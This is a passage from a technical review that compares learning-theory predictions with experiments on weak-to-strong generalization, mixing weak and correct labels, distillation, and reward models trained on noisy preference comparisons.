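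*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tests a version of this trade-off. It fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 first on weak labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, priced at $0.10 each, and then on high-quality labels, priced at $1 each. Spending the whole budget on weak labels works best up to $64, and spending it all on high-quality labels works best above $1,024. The theory predicts this switch because sampling noise causes most of the error when labels are few, and the supervisor's bias causes most of it when they are many. For D = 100 and a tilted supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time, averaging yx puts the crossover at about $250. This falls between $64 and $1,024, but D = 100 is a guess, so the agreement shows only that the orders of magnitude are compatible.

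### Objections to carrying the model over

Acceptability may not be one direction, and Checkervarty's results suggest that training would then need more examples. For any single kind of conversation, a probe reached half its gain after about 7 to 11 examples of that kind, whichever concept it was learning. But the concepts differed in how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to others. Probes trained on one kind had an AUROC on the other kinds of 0.98 for detecting high stakes and 0.80 for instruction following. On real conversations, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. Instruction following therefore behaves like several directions that training has to find separately, and a mixed dataset had to be about five times as large as one containing only the relevant kind of conversation.

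When the reward depends on several directions, the natural correction is to add up the labels needed for each one. This fits Awano and Suzuki's model, in which the reward is a sum of single-index parts. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) supports the correction for generic links, because the number of labels then need not grow with a higher power of d when there are several directions. The correction fails when the labels depend on a product of several components and there is no easier term for gradient descent to learn first.

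Text vectors are also not Gaussian. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) extends the limiting equations for SGD to other input distributions, but finds that the fluctuations around them can depend on the distribution. The result therefore only partly covers the plateau, because at a random start the fluctuations are as large as the signal. Some departures from the Gaussian model make learning easier. Unequal variances can lower D, and inputs with a nonzero mean tend to give the link a linear part, as Cornacchia and colleagues proved for random shifts.

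Nobody knows the link function that turns quality into human judgments, but if it is increasing and the inputs are Gaussian, its exact shape does not change the direction that a linear score learns. Kallus addresses language models trained directly on comparisons, where an unknown link could hide a distortion of the reward scale. Reward gaps must add up, so the gap between answers A and C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If the data connect enough answers in this way, only a uniform rescaling of the rewards is consistent with every sum. The data then determine the best policy once developers have chosen how far it may move from the reference model. The argument assumes that one link holds for all prompts, which is doubtful if labellers are more careful with some subjects than with others.

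Developers mostly train with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyse a simpler relative, signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, in *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*. They find that signSGD changes the effective learning rate, compresses and reshapes the noise, and rescales each coordinate separately. They offer a conjecture for Adam itself.

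For two-valued labels and round inputs, a short calculation suggests that replacing the entries of x by their signs does little damage. If the hidden direction is spread over many coordinates, the signs keep a share 2/π of the squared signal, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples. Taking signs can even help when labels are real-valued. With one example per step, it also replaces the label by its sign, which lowers k from 3 to 1 for z³ − 3z. Averaging gradients over a large batch before taking signs would weaken this effect.

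The last objection is that language models produce text, not a single score. The estimate applies most directly to reward models, which do produce a score. For the text-generating network, the closest theory is *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, whose simplified attention layer follows the same powers of d. For many targets, this layer learns faster than a network without attention, by a factor proportional to the sequence length. But the layer uses its weight vector twice, so reversing the vector's sign doesn't change the output. Without further changes, the layer can learn only even functions, whose exponent is at least 2. A plateau could therefore arise inside the network even when acceptability simply increases along one direction.

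In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become the training inputs, so the data change as the model learns. Rajaraman and Han point out that the information exponent is no longer a useful guide when the learner's choices shape the data. The estimate therefore covers training on a fixed set of judgments, but not the reinforcement learning that often follows.

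## Experiments with language models trained on a weaker model's labels

Most experiments with weak supervisors follow the design that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used at OpenAI:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on half of a correctly labelled dataset.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels.
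3. The researchers also train the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They report the result as

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

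All the models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The results differed a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
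| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling on ChatGPT data | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further pretraining on the answers, without labels: 10 to 20 points more |

Reward modelling is the task closest to the single-index model, and students gained least on it. Random errors in the human test labels cannot explain this, because they shrink the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, 1 − 2η. Burns and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the gain from further pretraining suggests that the models did not represent the preferred quality prominently enough. In the theory, this corresponds to a large effective dimension or a poor starting point.

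The confidence method replaces each label with a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current yes-or-no prediction. For the largest students, the prediction gets up to 75% of the weight. This works if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues also compared random and systematic errors at equal accuracy. They took frozen vectors that a mid-sized model had computed for science exam questions. The supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers. The supervisor could use only some of each vector's entries, while the student could use more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The supervisor trained on 10,000 correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 questions.

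The student barely improved on its supervisor when trained on these labels. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and a student trained on them became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries, and the student nearly matched the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips. Training had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts for an increasing link.

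Length bias had a similar effect in full fine-tuning. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence method, and from about 80% to 5% with it.

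With real weak supervisors, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. The linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi offers one possible explanation. In that model, a student with limited data mostly fails to learn errors along low-variance directions. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because models pretrained on human text have learned to predict human mistakes.

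The timing of the errors also fits the theory. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not seen any example twice by then, so it was learning the supervisor's general rule rather than memorising individual labels. The single-index student behaves the same way when it passes close to the target on its way to the supervisor.

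Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. On the language datasets, this was also about 10 points better than using the supervisor's held-out labels to decide when to stop. These figures are slightly too high because the peak is partly due to chance. Even so, a developer who has only the supervisor's labels to check against loses some of this gain.

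### Discarding labels that are probably wrong

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discarded most of the doubtful weak labels, and students trained on the rest matched students trained on correct labels in some tasks. They trained a small network, the trust function, that takes the supervisor's internal vector at the last token and predicts whether the supervisor's answer is correct. Training the trust function requires correct labels, but these can come from a different dataset. For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers trained it on one general-knowledge benchmark and applied it to five others. The student then trained only on the answers with the highest trust scores.

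The next table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
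| Competition maths | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The untrained students in the first three rows already beat their supervisors by a wide margin. The untrained Qwen3 student in the second row has already recovered 78% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress more strictly, starting from the untrained student's accuracy. By that measure, training on unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain in the first row, and training on filtered labels recovered 96%.

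In the last row, filtered weak labels did better than correct labels for a random selection of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Using puzzles that matched the filtered ones only in difficulty did not reproduce the advantage for the larger students.

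Selecting examples by the supervisor's stated or implied confidence was usually less effective. Burns and colleagues had tried something similar, but it helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. A supervisor can be confident in a wrong label even when its internal vectors may contain a sign of the error. In the theory, the filter lowers the floor by removing systematic errors.

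Filtering also helped a chain of students, in which each student labels data for the next. The final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without filtering, the chain added only one point.

The method still falls well short in the fourth row of the table. It also transfers poorly when the format of the task changes, for example from multiple choice to chess. More importantly for alignment, all three domains have answers that a program can check, and none involves human preferences, where the student models of Burns and colleagues did worst. A developer also cannot read the internal vectors of a human labeller. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

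### Students from every stage of pretraining

Yao and colleagues asked how much pretraining a student needs before it can surpass its supervisor. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and the supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The students learned to pick the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. Each trained for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

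The earliest students failed to beat their supervisors. Accuracy rose quickly for later students, then levelled off and fluctuated. This pattern appeared in both model families and on both kinds of data. For Pythia, the failures covered roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which all come from the first 3% of pretraining because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very densely at the start.

Yao and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition that matches their theorem about starts near the target. This interpretation is hard to accept because the student was a linear head, a single trainable vector, on top of a frozen network. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training such a head is a convex problem, so it has no plateau at a random start and no poor local minimum. Pretraining changed the vectors that the head received but did not give the head a better starting direction. The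 experiment therefore shows when the preferred quality became readable along one direction, not that gradient descent escaped a region where it had been stuck.

The later students' success is also evidence against the theorem's assumption that k is at least 3, because a linear head that learns anything suggests that k is 1.

A falling effective dimension could produce the same curve with k = 1. Both networks have 4,096-dimensional vectors, so the students had about one label per dimension. Suppose the supervisor is 67% accurate and its errors are random. If D is 4,096, averaging yx over 4,000 labels gives a student that is about 58% accurate, worse than its supervisor. If pretraining reduces D to 100, the same calculation gives 83%. Real supervisors' errors are not random, so these numbers only illustrate how a student could go from failure to success without a search phase.

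Other results support this reading. Burns and colleagues found similar gains when they trained linear heads on frozen language models. They also used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for training linear heads on newer vision networks pretrained without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the pictures correctly, and the best student classified 64.2% correctly.

Linear-probe accuracy predicted the students' success less well in other settings than for Pythia on harmlessness. The table gives the share of the variation between students (R²) that probe accuracy explained over the first 50 checkpoints, with pretraining loss for comparison:

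| Model and data | Probe accuracy | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the probe was no better than the loss. Much of the fit may also come from the contrast between the failed early checkpoints and the rest. For Pythia on harmlessness, the ordinary correlation is 0.95, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the checkpoints, is 0.76. For OLMo on the same data, the figures are 0.75 and 0.39. Probe accuracy is therefore better at identifying students that will fail than at ranking those that succeed.

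A linear head on frozen vectors may also understate what a model can learn. On a subset of the language datasets in the OpenAI experiments, linear heads trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the network on weak labels and then training a new linear head on correct labels gave 78%. So fine-tuning on weak labels improved the network's vectors, even though the student also learned some of the supervisor's errors.

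### Many weak labels or a few good ones

If weak labels improve the vectors, a few correct labels afterwards might fix the remaining errors. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, tests training on weak labels first and correct labels second. The paper assumes that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three datasets. The last column converts the best share of weak labels into approximate label counts.

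| Budget | Accuracy | Best purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 170 weak labels |
| $65 | 70% | 650 weak labels |
| $257 | 77% | 1,200 weak and 135 correct labels |
| $1,025 | 82% | 420 weak and 980 correct labels |
| $4,097 | 87% | 4,100 correct labels |

With a budget of $257, it is best to spend about half the money on each kind of label. Mixing the two helped less when the supervisor was more accurate, because weak labels alone then gave better results.

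The correct labels help here partly because the model trains on them last. A few correct labels have little effect when mixed into a large flawed dataset, but they can change the model when used in a second stage, after training on the weak labels is over.

Some cheap changes to the method also helped. At a budget of $65, adding two labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, even though the examples had weak labels. At $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the money for correct labels was spent on the examples the model was least certain about. This smaller gain could be due to chance, since the experiments used three random seeds and had errors of one to three points.

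Mallen and Belrose also varied the size of the student on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's vectors have twice as many dimensions, so if the number of labels needed were proportional to d, it would have needed twice as many. A smaller effective dimension or a better starting point would explain the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, though it used its existing output for "yes" and "no" instead of a new head, and earlier training may have prepared it for such questions.

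The prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels first used to train each weak supervisor, which would cost $8,000 at the stated rate. Leaving them out is reasonable if the supervisor stands in for people who already have some knowledge of the task, but the prices would understate the cost for a developer who has to build the supervisor first.

### When more labels from the teacher hurt

According to the theory, a student loses its advantage over a weaker supervisor if it has enough labels to copy that supervisor. Testing this takes far more labels than the experiments above used. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked at that scale in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. In distillation, a student learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.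 Some teachers were smaller than their students.

Some students predicted real text better than their weaker teachers, but only while distillation data was limited. With more data, their loss rose back towards the teacher's. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite this result in language models as evidence for the upper limit their theory puts on the number of useful weak labels.

Busbridge and colleagues fit a formula to their results in which the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a positive term that shrinks toward zero as the student gets larger and sees more data. Because that term is always positive, the formula cannot represent a student that is better than its teacher, so it does not explain the effect. The evidence for the gain and its disappearance comes from the individual training runs.

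These students started from random weights, so their gains count against Yao and colleagues' claim that pretraining is essential. However, distillation gives the student much more information than a yes-or-no label does, and it uses billions of examples instead of thousands. Pretraining could still be necessary in practice when labels are scarce.

Distillation shows the same trade-off between quantity and quality. Student models trained on a modest number of tokens learned more from a good teacher than from the text, but with enough tokens, training on the text was always at least as good because the teacher's errors no longer limited the result.

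Improving the teacher improved the student only up to a point. Beyond that, it made the student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well. Otherwise, the teacher's loss was enough to predict its effect on the student, whatever the teacher's size or training time. This need not contradict Li and Cai's result that accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value, because all these teachers had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text, so their errors were probably similar.

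### Thresholds and floors

The best-supported prediction is that a supervisor's systematic errors set a floor on the student's error. This floor appears in the linear experiment on exam questions, where the student could copy the supervisor exactly, and in distillation with very large amounts of data. The fall in accuracy during fine-tuning also suggests a floor, but those runs ended too early to show whether the student's accuracy would fall all the way back to its supervisor's level.

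Burns and colleagues showed that a student model can average out random errors in its labels. They did not vary the flip rate η and the number of labels together, so their results cannot confirm the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

None of the experiments could have detected the long plateau that theory predicts for k ≥ 3. A linear head on frozen vectors has no such plateau, and when the researchers trained the whole network, they mostly reported accuracy late in training. A short search phase would have been just as hard to detect. If the effective dimension is about 100, the estimate for pairwise judgments is that gradient descent needs roughly 590 comparisons to come within 45 degrees of the hidden direction, which is fewer than three batches in the OpenAI reward-modelling runs.

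The threshold in pretraining quality also remains untested. Researchers could look for it by taking an early checkpoint that fails with 4,000 labels and training the whole network on correct labels, increasing the number of labels to a million. If accuracy stayed near chance and then rose suddenly, and if later checkpoints needed fewer labels before the rise, a search phase would be a plausible explanation. A gradual improvement from the first few thousand labels would suggest that the early model lacked a readable direction and had to build one.

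## Experiments that vary the number and noise of preference labels

Mistakes in human comparisons of answers aren't marked, so researchers who study reward models often replace the humans with a large, trusted reward model, called the gold model. The gold model can label any number of pairs. Researchers can then corrupt a known share of the labels, train a smaller "proxy" reward model on the result, and compare its scores with the gold model's.

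### The first 2,000 comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and set aside a tenth for testing. They always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no errors. They mainly studied how a language model's gold score first rises and then falls as the model is optimized for the proxy's score. They also varied the number of comparisons and found that with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance.

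This looks like the plateau of the search phase. To check whether training had simply taken too few steps, Gao and colleagues went over the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The extra passes hardly helped, but more data did. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

A shortage of data doesn't necessarily produce a plateau, however. With an information exponent of 1, the squared overlap is at first proportional to the number of labels, and the loss falls in proportion to the squared overlap. On a logarithmic axis, this steady decline looks flat at first and then bends sharply. Between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, the improvement over chance grew from 0.0070 to 0.0383, or 5.4-fold, while an exponent of 1 predicts about fourfold. These two measurements can be explained without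 a plateau, though they can't rule out a short one.

The threshold also hardly depended on the size of the proxy. Larger models have wider vectors, so if k = 3 and the effective dimension grows with the width, the plateau should have lengthened as the square of the width. Gao and colleagues add that this finding contradicted other internal results at OpenAI and may be an artifact of their set-up.

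The k = 1 case does not fit perfectly either. If the proxies' probabilities were well calibrated, losses this high would imply an effective dimension of roughly 40,000 to 60,000, far more than the number of entries in these models' vectors. Training adjusted the whole network, so the proxies probably had to learn more than the final direction.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) covered a wider range with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 answers from a fixed language model and split them into 300 separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They fine-tuned every parameter of each proxy in a single pass.

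To test a proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and selected the answer with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers drawn per prompt. A larger N moves the selected answers further from the model's usual ones, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 at the largest N. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

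Their proposed law is that the gain over an average answer grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest divergence the developers allow. The experiment mainly tests the part that depends on M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs (R² = 0.992). Using log M instead gave 0.990, √M gave 0.803 and M gave 0.571. The first two are too close to separate at this size, although the larger proxies favoured √log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

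About three of the ten runs used 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so the close fit makes a plateau like the one Gao and colleagues' results suggested unlikely.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels were wrong. The same curve still fitted the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, though less tightly, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. If the errors had been random, they would have multiplied the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², or 9.3. Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on pairs whose options are nearly equally good, so the factor should be only about four for a learner that averages the product of label and difference. The paper does not test either figure, because it fits the clean and noisy curves separately and does not measure how many extra comparisons the noise required.

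### Why the law does not measure recovery of a direction

The theorem behind the law describes a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible answers whose rewards are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The upper bound has two parts:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those it has seen. The largest of N Gaussian numbers lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.
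2. A policy with divergence K from one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows.

Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

To show that a learner can achieve this rate, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of 2M, so for large M the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, each answer's share of wins averages out the errors, and the rate stays the same. In practice, the theorem implies that K should grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly three to ten times as many answers.

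This model contains no hidden direction, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about any other answer. A reward model, in contrast, uses its direction to score answers outside its training data. The logarithm comes from the extremes of the Gaussian distribution, because the best candidate gets slightly better as the list grows longer. In the single-index model, the overlap approaches 1 once M is well above the effective dimension, and further comparisons add almost nothing.

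The experiment tested the proxies on new prompts and new answers. Taken literally, the selection model predicts no gain on these, since none of the answers appeared in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over to other prompts, but the theorem does not explain how this happens.

A single-index learner could also produce the observed curve. Suppose a proxy needs 20,000 comparisons to come within 45 degrees of the hidden direction. After M comparisons, its overlap with that direction is about 1/√(1 + 20,000/M), and its best-of-N gain is proportional to the overlap. Fitting a + b√log M to this formula at ten points with the paper's spacing gives an R² of about 0.99, so the good fit doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

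Some of the growth may also come from the wider range of prompts or from the longer training. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and made one training step per 600 comparisons. The smallest run therefore used two prompts and one step, and the largest used 1,000 prompts and 500 steps.

### Ten times as many labels

Extra labels also bring modest gains on an existing preference dataset. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 72.1%. The newer Gemma 2 model of the same size reached 74.5% with only 40,000 comparisons, so better pretraining raised accuracy more than a tenfold increase in labels did.

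If a shortage of labels had caused all the errors, the single-index model with k = 1 would predict a rise from 69% to about 86%. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have other causes, such as mistakes in the test labels, systematic errors in the training labels, or qualities that the model's vectors don't represent well.

Duan and colleagues write the reward as a sum of non-negative factors and push most of them towards zero. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, their model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched the standard model trained on 20,000. When they corrupted 40% of the labels, it did about as well as the standard model with 10–20% corrupted. Restricting the factors this way may act like a lower effective dimension in the theory.

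### Corrupting the labels on purpose

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from corrupting a growing share of preference labels. Each label is a rating, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3, of how much better one answer is than the other, and their method learns the reward together with the cut-off points between levels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset with about 8,700 training comparisons, and corrupted the labels in two ways.

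Random corruption replaces a label with a random level. The new label favours the wrong answer about as often as the right one, so corrupting a share r of the labels is roughly like a flip rate of r/2, which makes the noise factor 1/(1 − r)². The other kind of corruption moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. The table gives average RewardBench scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Share corrupted | Equivalent flip rate | Noise factor | Predicted score, random levels | Actual score, random levels | Actual score, one-level shifts |
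|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | – | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 25% | 4 | 0.74 | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 16 | 0.64 | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 50% | infinite | 0.50 | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The predicted scores come from a rough calculation that assumes all of the clean model's errors are due to having too few labels. Under that assumption, a score of 0.843 corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees from the hidden direction, and the noise factor multiplies the square of the angle's tangent.

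The rule is fairly accurate up to 50% corruption but overstates the damage at 75%. Chance may explain part of that gap, because the scores are uneven. The reasoning score, for example, rose from 0.619 to 0.724 as corruption increased from 50% to 75%. The calculation also assumes that all of the clean model's errors are of the kind that label noise makes worse. If some have other causes, as Duan and colleagues' results suggest, extra noise should do less harm. A proper test would vary the number of labels as well as the share corrupted, to see whether 8,700 labels at 50% corruption match about 2,200 clean ones.

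Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level shifts "systematic", but the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, whatever the answers contain, so they average out. They also never reverse a preference, since a label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. Scores between 0.808 and 0.846 are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show that a reward model can withstand labellers who consistently favour long answers.

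### Several passes over the same errors

Label noise can do more damage than the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² predicts when training lasts several epochs, because the model may memorise the wrong labels. In a related five-epoch run with clean labels, Afsharrad and colleagues' method predicted the exact level for 60% of the training comparisons but only 30% of the test comparisons, so some memorisation is likely.

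In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of ordinary training on flipped labels to memorisation. They trained small networks on frozen vectors for up to 600 epochs, stopping early if progress ended. Ordinary training did worst of the 17 methods on all three datasets. Their method compares each label with those of similar answers and leaves out the examples that fit worst. On a dataset of safety ratings, it raised R² on clean test labels from 0.64 to 0.77. It worked best when the share of examples left out was close to the share of wrong labels.

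Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. With 20% random flips, a good answer has an 80% chance of being labelled "good". A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would sort every answer correctly but still have a mean squared error of 0.04 on clean labels. Part of the measured damage therefore reflects the model's confidence rather than the direction it learned.

Pan and colleagues also estimated the share of wrong labels in public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of SHP's 355,000 labels had been flipped at random, the dataset would be about as informative as 700 correct labels. But Cleanlab can also flag correct labels that are hard to predict, so the highest figures probably overstate the error rates.

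### Correcting an AI labeller with a few human labels

Instead of mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled dataset, where they have little influence, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use them to measure the AI labeller's errors. At each step, their method computes three gradients:

- g₁, from human labels on a small batch of n examples
- g₂, from AI labels on the same batch
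- g₃, from AI labels on a much larger batch

It then moves along g₂ + a(g₁ − g₂) + b(g₃ − g₂).

The difference g₁ − g₂ estimates the AI labeller's bias. With a = 1, the correction removes the bias on average, but the gradient inherits the sampling noise of the small human batch. The variance of that noise cannot fall below S/n, however many AI labels there are, where S is the part of the variance in the human-label gradients that the AI-label gradients can't account for. A smaller a leaves a share 1 − a of the bias in place and reduces the noise. The number b affects only the noise. With unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

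a = B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient.

For the labeller whose rule is tilted by 18 degrees, a learner that averages yx has B² of about 0.062 and S of about 0.36D, where D is the effective dimension. The formula then gives a = 1/2 when n is about 5.8D, which is roughly 580 human labels for D = 100 and 24,000 for D = 4,096. Correcting a bias that could point in any direction therefore takes a number of human labels proportional to the effective dimension, just as finding the direction does.

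ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. Frankel and colleagues tested it on about 78,000 comparisons. They trained only the final vector of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, which is close to the single-index setting. With human labels for 1% of the comparisons and AI labels that were wrong at random 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy. The best competing method reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%.

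The size of this advantage is surprising, because averaging should cancel out random flips. By the usual factor, 77,000 AI labels with 20% flips are equivalent to about 28,000 correct ones, yet simply pooling all the labels gave at most 70%. Every method made the same number of updates, which may have been too few for pooling to average out the errors.

Frankel and colleagues also used real reward models as labellers, whose errors depend on features such as length and formatting. In these runs, 5% of the comparisons had human labels. The last four columns give the accuracy of the trained model.

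| AI labeller | Agreement with humans | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring vector | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weakest labellers, pooling did worse than training on the human labels alone, while ABC-Align did better. In the first row, however, the trained model was less accurate than its labeller, so a developer would do better to use the labeller as the reward model.

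The last row is hard to explain. An untrained vector agrees with humans no more often than chance, and for such a poor labeller the formula gives an a close to 1, where ABC-Align becomes the full correction. ABC-Align's five-point advantage probably comes from something else, such as a regularising effect or random variation, which may also contribute to the results in the other rows.

ABC-Align also worked when Frankel and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model with DPO on about 60,000 comparisons. It reached 72% accuracy with human labels for 5% of the comparisons, while training on human labels alone reached 68% even with 30% of them labelled. The AI labels in this test had only random errors, at a rate of 10%, so the result shows that the method reduces the number of human labels needed, but not that it can correct a biased labeller during full fine-tuning.

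## Experiments on how few examples redirect a pretrained model

Developers also fine-tune the model that writes the answers, often on example answers rather than judgments. In several reported experiments, a few hundred or a few thousand examples broadly changed the model's behaviour. In the theory, so few examples can be enough if the exponent is 1 and the effective dimension is low, or if training starts close to the right direction. A low effective dimension or a good start would mean that pretraining has already made the direction prominent and fine-tuning mainly amplifies it.

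### A thousand example answers

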